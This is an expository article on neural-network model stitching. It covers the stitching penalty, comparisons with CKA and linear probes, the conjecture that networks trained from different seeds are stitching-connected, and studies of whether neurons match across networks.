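# Stitching connectivity and the claim that all successful networks learn similar representations

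## How two trained networks are joined and what the join measures

Two trained neural networks have stitching connectivity when the early layers of one can replace those of the other, at any depth, with little loss of accuracy, as long as a small trained layer connects the two parts. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak introduced the term in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021). They found the property in many pairs of image classifiers and took it as evidence for the much broader claim that all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations.

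### Equal accuracy, unknown insides

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new list. The numbers in the new list are the activations of the layer's neurons. In an image classifier, the first layer receives pixel values and the last gives a score for each class. A layer's representation is the list of activations it produces for each input. For example, the layer-5 representation of a photograph of a ship is the list of numbers layer 5 produces when the network is given that photograph. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write a representation as a table with one row per input and one column per neuron, and most methods of comparison start from two such tables.

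Training starts with random weights, which stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts step by step, using a small random batch of examples each time. A number called the random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the batches. Two networks trained with the same recipe but different seeds will almost certainly have different weights, even if they classify new images equally well. Do two such networks also process images in similar ways internally?

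Equal accuracy doesn't show that two networks have similar representations, because a network's activations can change without changing its output. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give a simple example in which a layer's activations are multiplied by any invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by the inverse, so the two changes cancel. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks of two linear layers, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. They found that networks can compute similar things with dissimilar representations, and different things with similar ones. They also found that a network whose output has to survive random noise in its weights has far less freedom, and must use representations specific to its task. Only experiments can show whether ordinary training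 produces such differences in representation.

Bansal and colleagues describe two extreme possibilities. In the "snowflakes" scenario, networks that differ in architecture (the layout of their layers), training objective or even just random starting values end up with completely incompatible internals. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike, all successful networks end up with roughly the same representations. For example, every good vision network would contain curve detectors, and better networks would contain better ones.

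The paper draws two predictions from the Anna Karenina scenario:

- "All roads lead to Rome": if two networks are both successful, it should be possible to plug the internals of one into the other without a significant loss of performance, even when their starting values, architectures or tasks differ.
- "More is better": a network with more data, more width or more training should have a better version of the same representations, so plugging its internals into a weaker network should make the weaker one more accurate.

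A clear failure of either prediction would be strong evidence against the claim that all successful networks learn similar representations. Success is evidence for the claim only to the extent that it would be unlikely if each network learned a different representation, and that depends on how hard the stitching test is to pass.

### The procedure

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). They trained "stitching layers" between parts of different image classifiers and called the results "Franken-CNNs". Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues took up the method in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), in the same year as Bansal and colleagues and independently of them.

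1. Take two trained networks and freeze both, so that none of their weights changes again. One of them, the sender, will supply the early layers. The other, the receiver, will supply the late layers.
2. Choose a layer *l*. Keep the sender up to and including layer *l*, and keep the receiver from the layer after it.
3. Put a new layer, the stitching layer, between the two pieces.
4. Train the stitching layer, and nothing else, on the receiver's task, using the training images and their labels.
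5. Measure the error of the whole stitched model on the test images, and subtract the error of the intact receiver.

The result of the subtraction is the stitching penalty. Write *A* for the receiver, *B* for the sender and *s* for the stitching layer, which comes from some family *S* of allowed maps. Then

$$\text{penalty} = \min_{s \in S}\ \mathrm{Err}(A_{>l} \circ s \circ B_{\le l}) \;-\; \mathrm{Err}(A)$$

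where the small circles mean "applied after", so that an image passes through the sender's early layers, then the stitching layer, then the receiver's late layers. If the intact receiver misclassifies 5% of test images and the stitched model 7%, the penalty is 2 percentage points.

The choice of the family *S* matters a great deal. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images in 2021, the activations at a layer form a grid with a list of numbers, the channels, at each position. Bansal and colleagues use a 1×1 convolution as the stitching layer, which multiplies the channel list at every position by the same matrix. It can mix channels but cannot move information between positions. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and keeps a list of numbers (a token) for each, and there they apply the same linear map to every token. These stitching layers are small. The matrix has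 4,096 weights between two layers of 64 channels, and about 590,000 in their vision transformer, where each token has 768 numbers.

Lenc and Vedaldi explain why the stitching layer should be simple. If the sender's early layers lose no information about the image, some map to the receiver's representation always exists, because one could run those layers backwards to recover the image and then run the receiver's early layers on it. The useful question is therefore whether a simple map is enough. Bansal and colleagues also require the stitched model to have the same architecture as the networks it came from. A 1×1 convolution meets this condition because its matrix folds into the neighbouring layer. They also tried larger convolutions, up to 9×9, between two networks with different seeds, and the test error hardly changed.

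Most of their experiments used two standard convolutional networks, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ResNet-50 on the much larger ImageNet collection. They placed a batch normalisation step, which rescales activations, before and after the 1×1 convolution to make training easier. They cut the networks only between blocks of layers.

The formula assumes the best possible stitching layer. Gradient training finds a good one, but not necessarily the best, so a measured penalty can be too high. Csiszárik and colleagues found that the starting point affects the outcome, and got their most stable results when they started from a least-squares fit between the two sets of activations. This fit can also be used alone, a method they call direct matching. It chooses the map that best reproduces the receiver's own activations at the join and ignores the labels. They use the name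 task-loss matching for training on the task, as in step 4, and all of Bansal and colleagues' results rely on it.

### Reading the penalty

A penalty of zero means that the sender's early layers work as well for the receiver as its own did. A positive penalty means that accuracy fell, and a negative one means that it rose, as "more is better" predicts for a stronger sender. The 2021 paper mistakenly says that a representation is at least as good as the receiver's own when the penalty is "non-negative". The paper defines the penalty as the stitched model's error minus the receiver's, so the penalty would have to be zero or below. Perhaps the mistake arose because the paper gives test accuracy as an example of a loss, and with accuracy the direction reverses. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues defines the measure as the stitched model's quality, such as its accuracy, minus the receiver's,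 so a drop in performance gives a negative number.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define the penalty more exactly. Suppose the error is cross-entropy, the loss used to train most classifiers, which rises as a network gives the right answer a lower probability. The penalty is then the amount of information about the label that the receiver's late layers can extract from the receiver's early layers but not from the sender's, whichever allowed stitching layer is used. Their version cannot fall below zero, so it measures how much information is lost with a worse sender but not how much is gained with a better one.

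The penalty therefore depends on not only the two representations but also the task, the receiver's late layers and the family of stitching layers. It also depends on which network is the sender. Almudévar and Ortega illustrate this with the input and output of a single layer. The layer itself maps input to output, but there may be no map back, because the layer may have discarded information. So a fair test of whether two representations carry the same information about a task needs a join in each direction.

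### A case with two neurons

Suppose the receiver's early layers end in two neurons with activations *u*₁ and *u*₂, and its late layers compute *u*₁ − *u*₂. A positive result means "cat" and a negative result means "dog". For one picture of a cat, *u*₁ = 3 and *u*₂ = 1, so the result is 2.

The sender has learned exactly the same two neurons, but in the opposite order, so for this picture it gives (1, 3). Plug that straight into the receiver's late layers and they compute 1 − 3 = −2, which means "dog". Every answer comes out reversed, although the two networks have learned the same thing. A stitching layer with the matrix

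$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

swaps the two numbers back, and the penalty is zero.

Other matrices work as well as the swap. One with rows (0, 0) and (1, −1) turns (1, 3) into (0, −2), and 0 − (−2) is again 2. The final answer is correct for every picture, but the activations entering the late layers differ from those the receiver's own early layers would have produced. Task-loss matching allows this matrix, although direct matching would rule it out. This is one reason why Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, object to treating a low penalty as a sign of sameness. Bansal and colleagues view stitching more favourably, saying that for linear maps it tests whether one representation can be transformed into the other within the subspace that matters for low loss.

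### Why not a simpler or a stronger test

Bansal and colleagues describe stitching as a "happy middle" between other ways of testing whether one network's internals suit another.

Plugging the sender's early layers directly into the receiver without a stitching layer, the simplest method, fails because the order of neurons is arbitrary. Lenc and Vedaldi tried this with real classifiers and found an error above 99% on ImageNet. With a trained stitching layer and a sender trained on the same images as the receiver, the error fell to between 43% and 50%, depending on the depth of the cut. The intact receiver, AlexNet, had an error of 43%.

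Full fine-tuning, at the other extreme, keeps the sender's early layers fixed and retrains all the late layers, which can then make up for almost any flaw in the early ones. Bansal and colleagues tried this on ResNet-164, a very deep network, with untrained early layers and found that fine-tuning can fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one.

A third option is the linear probe, a single linear classifier trained on a layer's activations, whose accuracy serves as a score for the layer. This score is a poor guide to the quality of early layers, because the classes are not yet linearly separable there. An early layer of an excellent network will nearly always score below a late layer of a poor one. Stitching avoids this problem because it uses the receiver's late layers as a powerful nonlinear decoder. A probe also does not test whether one network could use the other's representation.

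### Centered kernel alignment

The main rival in 2021 was centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 that Kornblith and colleagues had introduced for comparing networks two years earlier. Their idea was to avoid matching neurons to neurons. Feed the same *n* examples to both networks and subtract each neuron's average, which gives two tables of activations, *X* and *Y*. Within each network, take the dot product between every pair of examples. The resulting *n* × *n* tables, *XX*ᵀ and *YY*ᵀ, record which examples lie close together and which far apart. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables, each read as one long list of numbers, and in its linear form it reduces to

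$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where the double bars with subscript *F* mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Reordering the neurons, rotating the whole set of activations or scaling it evenly leaves the score unchanged, so the two networks in the example above have a CKA of exactly 1. Stretching some directions more than others does change it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted it that way. They proved that an index which ignores every invertible linear map cannot tell representations apart once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples (and the activations have full rank).

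Bansal and colleagues mainly object that CKA counts features whether or not anything depends on them. If 1,000 useless coordinates of random noise are added to a representation, CKA between the old and new versions drops, even though the useful features are the same. In the two-neuron case, if *u*₁ and *u*₂ are uncorrelated and have the same variance as each noise coordinate, CKA falls to √(2/1002), or about 0.04. A stitching layer gives the 1,000 extra coordinates a weight of zero. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) derive the general result that when strong noise fills many dimensions, CKA between otherwise identical representations is at most about √(*k*/*P*), where *k* is the number of dimensions that carry signal and *P* is the number of inputs. With ten such dimensions and 10,000 inputs, that is about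 0.03.

How much this matters for real networks depends on how much of their activity is idle in this way, which the thought experiment does not show. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a mathematical treatment of when networks must align, proves that even an exact alignment of its "weak" kind does not force raw CKA to be high, because networks remain free to rescale, duplicate or add redundant features. It also shows that removing those freedoms repairs the fault, making CKA perfect for exactly aligned networks.

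The 2021 paper raises three other objections to CKA. First, CKA is symmetric, so it can show that two representations differ but not which one is better, and the "more is better" claim is about which one is better. Second, its units are hard to interpret. It is hard to say what the difference between a CKA of 0.9 and one of 0.8 means, while a stitching penalty of 3% means that the swap lowers accuracy by three percentage points. Third, CKA ignores some differences that matter. Shuffling the positions of all pixels is mathematically a kind of rotation, so it leaves CKA unchanged even though it destroys the spatial structure of the image. A 1×1 convolution cannot undo such a shuffle, so stitching can detect the damage.

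These are good reasons to prefer stitching for the questions Bansal and colleagues ask, though they acknowledge that each comparison requires training and that the result holds for only one task. They also favour stitching because its results agree better than CKA's with the intuition that well-performing networks learn similar representations. This argument is weaker, because that intuition is the hypothesis under test, and a measure's tendency to agree with a hypothesis doesn't make it better evidence for that hypothesis.

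### The control with an untrained sender

Even a linear stitching layer is trained, so it might make up for features that the sender lacks. To check, Bansal and colleagues joined an untrained sender with random weights to a fully trained receiver in the usual way. The penalty would have stayed low at every cut if the stitching layer could learn the task by itself, but it was high on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, especially when the cut came late in the network. At those depths, a linear map cannot turn random features into something that the receiver's few remaining layers can use.

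At the earliest layers, however, the penalty was low. According to the paper's appendix, this shows that the early layers of networks behave much like random ones, and CKA shows the same pattern for the same pair. The penalty is probably low because a few random layers scramble an image without destroying much of its content, and a receiver with nearly all its layers remaining can recover from that. Whatever the cause, a low penalty at the first few layers is weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing, because an untrained sender gets a low penalty there too. The penalty for a trained sender is most informative at depths where an untrained sender would get a high one.

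## Stitching connectivity between networks trained from different random seeds

A single join compares two networks at one depth. Stitching connectivity asks for more, because the join has to work at every depth.

### The sequence of stitched models

Bansal and colleagues define the property for two trained networks *A* and *B* that have the same architecture and *L* layers. For every *i* from 0 to *L* they build a stitched model *S*ᵢ, which takes its first *i* layers from *B* and the rest from *A*:

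$$S_i = A_{>i} \circ s_i \circ B_{\le i}$$

They train a separate stitching layer *s*ᵢ for each join. The first model in the sequence, *S*₀, is simply *A*, and the last is simply *B*. For a network with three layers the whole sequence is

$$\begin{aligned} S_0 &= A_3 \circ A_2 \circ A_1 \\ S_1 &= A_3 \circ A_2 \circ s_1 \circ B_1 \\ S_2 &= A_3 \circ s_2 \circ B_2 \circ B_1 \\ S_3 &= B_3 \circ B_2 \circ B_1 \end{aligned}$$

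where the image enters on the right. *A* and *B* are stitching-connected if every model in the sequence has a test error comparable to *A*'s. One bad join is enough to break the property, however good the others are. The definition gives no number for "comparable", so how strict it is depends on the reader.

In this sequence *B* is always the sender, although the definition refers to stitching the networks "to each other". The direction hardly matters for two networks that differ only in their seed, since either could have been called *A*, but it matters more for networks trained in different ways.

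Bansal and colleagues compare the sequence to mode connectivity, the property that a continuous path of low-error weight settings links two trained networks. The sequence is also a kind of path, but it has only *L* steps, and at each step all layers except one come unchanged from *A* or *B*.

### Does a stitched model keep the original architecture?

The comparison with a path works best if every *S*ᵢ has the same architecture as *A* and *B*. That depends on whether the stitching layer can be merged into the layer next to it. Suppose the receiver's next layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix *W*, adds a list of constants *b* and then applies its nonlinear function. Suppose also that the stitching layer turns the sender's activations *z* into *Mz* + *c*. Then

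$$W(Mz + c) + b = (WM)\,z + (Wc + b)$$

so one layer with weights *WM* and constants *Wc* + *b* does the work of both. The batch normalisation steps around the stitching layer cause no trouble. Once training is over they only rescale and shift each channel by fixed amounts, so they become part of *M* and *c*.

In the earlier example with two neurons, the receiver's late layers compute *u*₁ − *u*₂, so *W* is (1, −1). Multiplying *W* by the matrix that swaps the neurons gives (−1, 1), and the merged layer computes −1 + 3 = 2 from the sender's activations (1, 3). The other matrix that worked, with rows (0, 0) and (1, −1), also gives (−1, 1). The two stitching layers produce different activations at the join, but merging either one gives the same network.

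A convolution works in the same way, with *M* multiplied into the weights at each kernel position. The result is exact except at the edge of the image, where the convolution pads with zeros to which the stitching layer never added *c*.

Residual networks are harder. A block in a ResNet computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h + F(h))$$

where *F* consists of two or more convolutions with batch normalisation, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The plain *h* in the sum travels along a skip connection, which bypasses the convolutions and usually has no weights. With a stitching layer in front of the block (and *c* left out for simplicity), the block computes ReLU(*Mz* + *F*(*Mz*)). The matrix merges into the first convolution inside *F*, but on the skip connection there is nothing for it to merge into. Merging it backwards into the sender fails too, because the sender's last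 block ends in a ReLU, and a matrix cannot in general pass through one.

So at most joins between residual blocks, *S*ᵢ is the original architecture plus one extra matrix on a skip connection. In ResNet-18, however, three of the eight blocks change the number of channels, and *M* can merge into the 1×1 convolution on their skip connections. *M* also merges after the last block, where the network only averages over positions and applies a linear classifier. A vision transformer has skip connections without weights around every attention and feed-forward step, so *M* cannot merge between its blocks.

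Bansal and colleagues state the merging claim for convolutional networks in general and do not discuss skip connections, although their joins in ResNets all lie between blocks. Their error measurements don't depend on the claim, and the extra matrix is small compared with the roughly 11 million weights of ResNet-18. But strictly, the *S*ᵢ all share one architecture only when the networks are plain chains of layers.

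### The conjecture about SGD

Bansal and colleagues then state a general, informal conjecture. For "natural architectures and data-distributions", two networks of the same architecture will be stitching-connected if both are trained with SGD, using independent random seeds and independent training sets from the same distribution. Elsewhere in the paper they state the claim for "almost all" or "typical" minima that SGD reaches, where a minimum is a setting of the weights at which no small change lowers the loss on the training data.

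The qualifiers "typical" and "natural" make the conjecture hard to refute. "Typical" makes it a claim about probability, so a few failed pairs would not count against it. The word also excludes unusual starting points, and Bansal and colleagues cite work in which networks that started from different weights ended at minima with very different properties. "Natural" is undefined, so a defender could always dismiss an architecture that fails as unnatural.

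The conjecture also goes beyond the main experiment by covering networks trained on independent training sets. The two CIFAR-10 networks in that experiment differ only in their starting weights, so they learned from the same 50,000 images.

### Six architectures on CIFAR-10

For the main experiment, Bansal and colleagues trained two networks for each of six architectures. Three were versions of ResNet-18 with 32, 64 or 128 channels in the first layer. The others were the deeper ResNet-164, a plain five-layer convolutional network called Myrtle-CNN, and a vision transformer with 12 blocks. The two transformers were trained on CIFAR-5m, about five million synthetic images made to resemble CIFAR-10, but the stitching used the real CIFAR-10.

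At every join in all six architectures, the stitched model's test error stayed close to that of the intact networks. The paper plots the errors and summarizes them as "up to 3% error", which means increases of up to about 3 percentage points.

An increase of 3 percentage points in error is very small compared with the 90% error of guessing among ten classes, but it is larger relative to the network's own error. The ResNet-18 networks that Balogh and Jelasity trained on CIFAR-10 had an average error of 6.4%, and 3 more points would increase such a network's mistakes by almost half.

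The stitching layer probably contributed little to these results. A 9×9 convolution has 81 times as many weights as a 1×1 convolution and can also combine neighbouring positions. If the stitching layer were supplying features that the sender lacked, the larger version should have reached a clearly lower error, but it did not. The sender's channels at each position therefore probably already contain most of what the receiver needs.

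The experiment used only two networks per architecture, so it provides little evidence about how often a pair might fail. Supporting a claim about almost all pairs would take many more than its six successful examples.

### Networks trained on disjoint data

Two networks trained on the same images could be similar partly because both have memorised them. Training on disjoint sets of images removes this possibility and also comes closest to the wording of the conjecture. Bansal and colleagues report that "a similar result holds" for such networks, but they give no numbers, so it is unclear whether the penalties were as low as with shared data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so at least one network in each pair must have trained on 25,000 or fewer.

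Hospitals often cannot share patient images, but they can share trained networks. In *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data*, Guijt, Thierens and colleagues (2025) joined networks that mark out anatomical structures in medical images, each trained on only one party's data. The networks did notably worse on other parties' data than on their own. Combining the final predictions of several networks improved generalisation but lowered performance on each party's own data. A well-placed pair of stitching layers, one in each direction, brought that performance back to a competitive level and kept the better generalisation.

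This supports the conjecture only loosely. The task is harder than the conjecture requires because the parties' data come from different distributions. But the test is also easier in one way, because Guijt and colleagues average the translated activations with the receiver's own instead of replacing them, so the receiver never relies on the sender's features alone.

### The parallel result of Csiszárik and colleagues

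Csiszárik and colleagues ran more repetitions and reported more numbers. They trained pairs of networks with the same architecture but different starting weights and a different order of training images, and averaged their results over ten runs. Tiny-10, a simple ten-layer network, classified CIFAR-10 images with 86.6% accuracy, and ResNet-20 did so with 92.0%. The third architecture, Inception V1, learned to predict 40 yes-or-no attributes of faces in CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs.

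They train the stitching layer slightly differently from Bansal and colleagues. Starting from the least-squares fit, they train it to reproduce the receiver's final class probabilities instead of the correct labels. They also tried training on the labels and got very similar results. They score each stitched model by relative accuracy, which is its accuracy divided by the receiver's.

Without a stitching layer, the joins failed badly. The average cross-entropy between the stitched model's predictions and the receiver's was 7.0 for Tiny-10 and 4.7 for ResNet-20. A model that gave all ten classes equal probability would score 2.3, so the stitched models put high probability on the wrong classes. With a trained stitching layer, ResNet-20 reached nearly perfect relative accuracy at most joins, and Tiny-10 performed well at all of them.

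For the faces, relative accuracy lay between 99.84% and 100.08% at all nine joins. These figures are flattering, because for most of the 40 descriptions one answer is much more common than the other. Always giving the more common answer scores 87.63% on the same scale. Even so, the worst join lost only about 1% of the receiver's gain over that baseline. Direct matching, which uses the least-squares fit alone, also did well, with relative accuracies of at least 98.7%, although it failed at several layers on ResNet-20.

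The clearest exception came right after the first convolution of ResNet-20, where relative accuracy fell to 80%, a penalty of about 18 points for a network with 92% accuracy. Csiszárik and colleagues still count this as a match, which is fair when the comparison is with no stitching layer. But these networks don't meet the standard for stitching connectivity, which requires a low penalty at every layer.

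The early failure is odd, since in ResNet-18 even an untrained sender did well at the first layers. The width of the networks may explain it. The first layer of this ResNet-20 has only 16 channels, against 64 in the standard ResNet-18, and two networks with so few channels may keep different parts of the image. Csiszárik and colleagues also joined ResNet-20 networks of up to four times the normal width, and relative accuracy rose clearly with width. If this explanation is right, the conjecture describes wide networks better than narrow ones, and "natural architectures" would have to mean architectures with enough channels.

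### Joins from 2025 and 2026

Balogh and Jelasity (2025) ran the largest set of stitching tests between networks trained from different seeds. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers, identical within each group except for their starting weights, and stitched all 45 pairs in each group on CIFAR-10. When the stitching layer was trained on the task, relative accuracy was excellent in most cases. Testing 45 pairs per architecture gives much better evidence for a claim about "almost all pairs" than testing one.

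They also joined layers at different depths, which Bansal and colleagues did not do in their experiment on seeds. Many of these joins worked just as well. For a given layer in one ResNet-18, the layer at the same depth in the other network gave the highest accuracy only 35% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected from a random pick among the eight blocks. For the transformers the figure was 10%, barely above the 8.3% expected from a random pick among 12 blocks. So networks trained from different seeds can be joined at matching depths, as the conjecture predicts, but this doesn't show that the matching layers are especially similar.

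Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, extended the test to more architectures and larger images. They used ResNet-18, a small vision transformer and VGG-16 (an older convolutional network without skip connections) on CIFAR-10. They used ResNet-18 and a larger transformer on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. In each case they joined one fixed receiver to three senders trained from different seeds.

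Their score compares the stitched model with the receiver image by image. It is 1 when the two give identical probabilities to every class, and it approaches 0 when they favour different classes. Under standard stitching the score stayed high. As the cut moved deeper, it fell fairly smoothly from 1, where no layer has been replaced, to the level at which the two intact networks agree. Two networks with equal accuracy make some different mistakes, and the stitched model's mistakes gradually shift from the receiver's to the sender's, a change that accuracy alone would hide. Athanasiadis and colleagues do not regard these high scores as proof of similarity, and propose a stricter, "invariance-aware" test.

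*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes an experiment that connected autoencoders without a trained stitching layer. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that list. For each of four image collections, the experiment used five autoencoders trained from different seeds and connected their encoders directly to one another's decoders. The rebuilt images were wrong with ordinary representations, but almost indistinguishable from those of the intact networks with relative representations, which describe each image by its similarity to a fixed set of reference images. Relative representations reduced the error by a factor of 5 to 35.

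Relative representations discard the coordinates and keep only which images lie close together. The result therefore suggests that networks trained from different seeds learn largely the same distances between images and differ mainly in the coordinates they use. However, these autoencoders were trained with relative representations from the start. Ordinary networks are not, so the distances they learn might be less similar.

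### Why the result might reveal a bias of SGD

Bansal and colleagues consider stitching connectivity most interesting for overparameterised networks, which have many more weights than they need to fit their training data. For such a network, exponentially many settings of the weights reach the lowest possible training error, even if one ignores differences in the order of neurons. Each of these solutions could in principle use a different method to classify images, such as memorising its particular training set. Pairs of trained networks can still be stitched together, though one might expect most pairs to be incompatible if SGD were equally likely to reach any of these solutions. Bansal and colleagues therefore conclude that SGD is biased towards solutions with essentially the same internal representations. This bias is implicit because the training objective does not require such representations.

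The argument assumes that incompatible solutions are common among all the settings that fit the training data. Nobody doubts that such solutions exist, but that doesn't show that they would fail the stitching test or that they make up a large share of the total. Testing this would require stitching together solutions found by some method other than SGD, which Bansal and colleagues did not do. Their untrained sender shows that a network can fail the test, but it doesn't fit the training data, so it isn't one of the solutions in question.

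Even if training does favour compatible solutions, SGD may not be the cause. Csiszárik and colleagues also trained networks with Adam, a related method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, and could match every pair they tested. Balogh and Jelasity used Adam for all their CIFAR-10 networks. Compatibility is therefore not unique to plain SGD, but Adam also follows gradients computed on small random batches, so both methods may share a bias towards compatible solutions.

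The architecture and the data could also be responsible. A given architecture can compute only certain kinds of features easily, and the early layers of ResNet-18 can be stitched together well even before training. The result with disjoint training sets points to the data, because such sets share only the distribution they come from. Any network that classifies new pictures of ships and cats correctly must rely on regularities in that distribution, whatever method was used to train it. Noise could also play a part, because training on random batches adds a kind of noise, and in Braun, Grant and Saxe's linear networks the need to withstand noise restricted the choice of representations. The different-seed experiments keep the architecture, the data distribution and the training method fixed, so they cannot separate these explanations.

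## Whether two such networks differ only in the order of their neurons

A low stitching penalty cannot confirm that two networks trained from different seeds differ only in the order of their neurons. This would be the simplest explanation for the low penalty, because the stitching layer would only have to reorder the neurons, but a linear stitching layer can do much more than that. Direct comparisons of neurons are evidence against this explanation for networks of ordinary width.

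### Grades of sameness

Two networks with the same architecture can be the same in several senses, listed here from the strictest to the loosest:

- Identical weights: every weight in one network equals the corresponding weight in the other.
- Identical up to reordering: one network turns into the other when its neurons change places within each layer.
- Equal up to a linear map: at a given layer, one matrix turns the activations of the first network into those of the second, for every input.
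- Interchangeable for the task: the early layers of one network can replace those of the other with no loss of accuracy. The stitching penalty measures this.

Each kind of sameness implies those below it, but not those above it. A reordering is a linear map whose matrix has a single 1 in each row and column and 0s elsewhere. A stitching layer that reproduces the receiver's activations exactly also reproduces the receiver's outputs.

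Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change what a network computes, as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match. A layer of 64 neurons has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders. Random starting weights favour none of them, so two training runs will almost never end with the same order.

Bansal and colleagues point out that the kinds of stitching layer allowed determine which differences between networks don't affect the penalty. If the layer could only reorder neurons, a low penalty would mean that the networks match neuron for neuron, at least in what matters for the task. They allowed any linear map, so their results concern only similarity up to a linear map, which is a looser standard.

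A linear map can relate two layers in which no single neurons match. Suppose one network has two neurons with activations *a* and *b*, and the other has neurons with activations *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Half the sum of the second pair is *a* and half the difference is *b*, so both layers carry the same information. But if *a* and *b* are uncorrelated and vary equally, no neuron has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in the other network. With four neurons, the second network could have

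$$a+b+c+d,\quad a+b-c-d,\quad a-b+c-d,\quad a-b-c+d$$

and every correlation would be 0.5 or −0.5. If 64 neurons are mixed in the same way, the correlations shrink to 0.125, and a linear map still converts one layer into the other exactly.

### The search for matching neurons

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, looked for matching neurons in four networks similar to AlexNet. The networks had different seeds and almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, between 58.65% and 58.84%. For each channel in one network, Li and colleagues computed the correlation with every channel at the same layer of another. Some channels had a nearly perfect counterpart, but many had none with a correlation above 0.5:

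| Convolutional layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels with no match above 0.5 | 17% | 37% | 63% | 92% | 75% |

They then trained a 1×1 convolution to predict one network's channels from the other's, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero. On average, 4.7 channels were enough to predict a channel in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. Li and colleagues concluded that small groups of neurons cover the same subspaces in different networks, although the individual neurons differ.

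In layers three to five, the predictions were poor even without the penalty. Their errors were 0.43 to 0.48, close to the error of about 0.5 for a map with nearly all its weights forced to zero. But a mild penalty lowered the errors to between 0.38 and 0.44, so the fit without the penalty was not the best available, and these figures don't rule out a good linear map.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, replaced these techniques with a precise definition. They describe each neuron *v* by the list **z**ᵥ of its activations over many inputs. A set of neurons *X* in one network and a set *Y* in the other form an ε-approximate match if

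$$\mathrm{dist}(\mathbf{z}_x, \mathrm{span}(\mathbf{z}_Y)) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert \mathbf{z}_x\rVert \quad\text{for every } x \text{ in } X$$

and the same holds with *X* and *Y* exchanged. Here span(**z**_Y) means every list that a weighted sum of *Y*'s lists can produce. With ε = 0 the match is exact. Their algorithm starts with both complete layers and removes any neuron that the other side cannot express closely enough. It repeats this until every remaining neuron passes, and the score is the share of neurons that remain.

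Wang and colleagues applied the measure to VGG and ResNet networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with five seeds per experiment and several values of ε. Most convolutional layers scored very low, and in deep networks the score was almost zero. Layers near the input and output sometimes scored higher, which the researchers attribute to the networks having the same images and correct answers.

A small difference between the networks can reduce the score to zero. Suppose the two layers of 64 mixed neurons share 63 of their 64 underlying features, and the second network's remaining feature is one that the first network lacks. Each of the second network's neurons contains a little of that feature, and lies 0.125 of its length away from the nearest thing the first network can express. With ε = 0.1, the algorithm removes all of these neurons and then all of the first network's neurons, so the score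 is zero. Wang and colleagues tried several thresholds, so this may not explain their whole result, but they also ask whether their measure is the wrong one.

Neither study contradicts the low stitching penalties. Li and colleagues' correlations test whether neurons match one to one, which a linear stitching layer does not require. Wang and colleagues' score counts every neuron equally, whereas the stitching penalty depends only on activity that changes the receiver's answers. Two networks can therefore differ in most of their neurons, and in much of their activity, and still be interchangeable for the task. For the same reason, low penalties do not show that the layers are equal up to a linear map. Bansal and colleagues call the representations "essentially equivalent", but their evidence supports this only in the sense that the representations are interchangeable for the task.

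*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) suggests that neurons fail to match partly because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so each neuron responds to several. Small models with 64 possible features and 16 or 32 neurons combined features in their neurons differently from one seed to the next, and almost no neuron had a counterpart with a correlation of 0.5. Sparse autoencoders, which separate mixed features, greatly increased the agreement, and with 32 neurons it approached the maximum of 1. Language models also have few matching neurons. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison of five GPT-2 models in which only 1–5% of neurons met the threshold for being universal.

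### Paths through weight space

Another way to compare networks is by their weights. A network with a million weights is a point in a million-dimensional space, and training moves it toward points with low loss. Mode connectivity means that a path of low loss joins two such points. In 2018 two groups, led by Garipov and by Draxler, found such paths between independently trained networks. The paths curve because the loss is usually high along the straight line between the two points.

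Stitching connectivity gives a sequence of networks instead of a path. In the earlier three-layer example, with each stitching layer merged into the layer after it, the layers of two successive models are

$$S_1:\; B_1,\; A_2s_1,\; A_3 \qquad\qquad S_2:\; B_1,\; B_2,\; A_3s_2$$

The step from *S*₁ to *S*₂ changes the second and third layers together. Neither change works alone, because *A*₃ needs *s*₂ to handle activations from *B*₂. The experiments measure the error of *S*₁ and *S*₂ but not of the networks between them, whose loss could be high. Bansal and colleagues call the two properties complementary and derive neither from the other.

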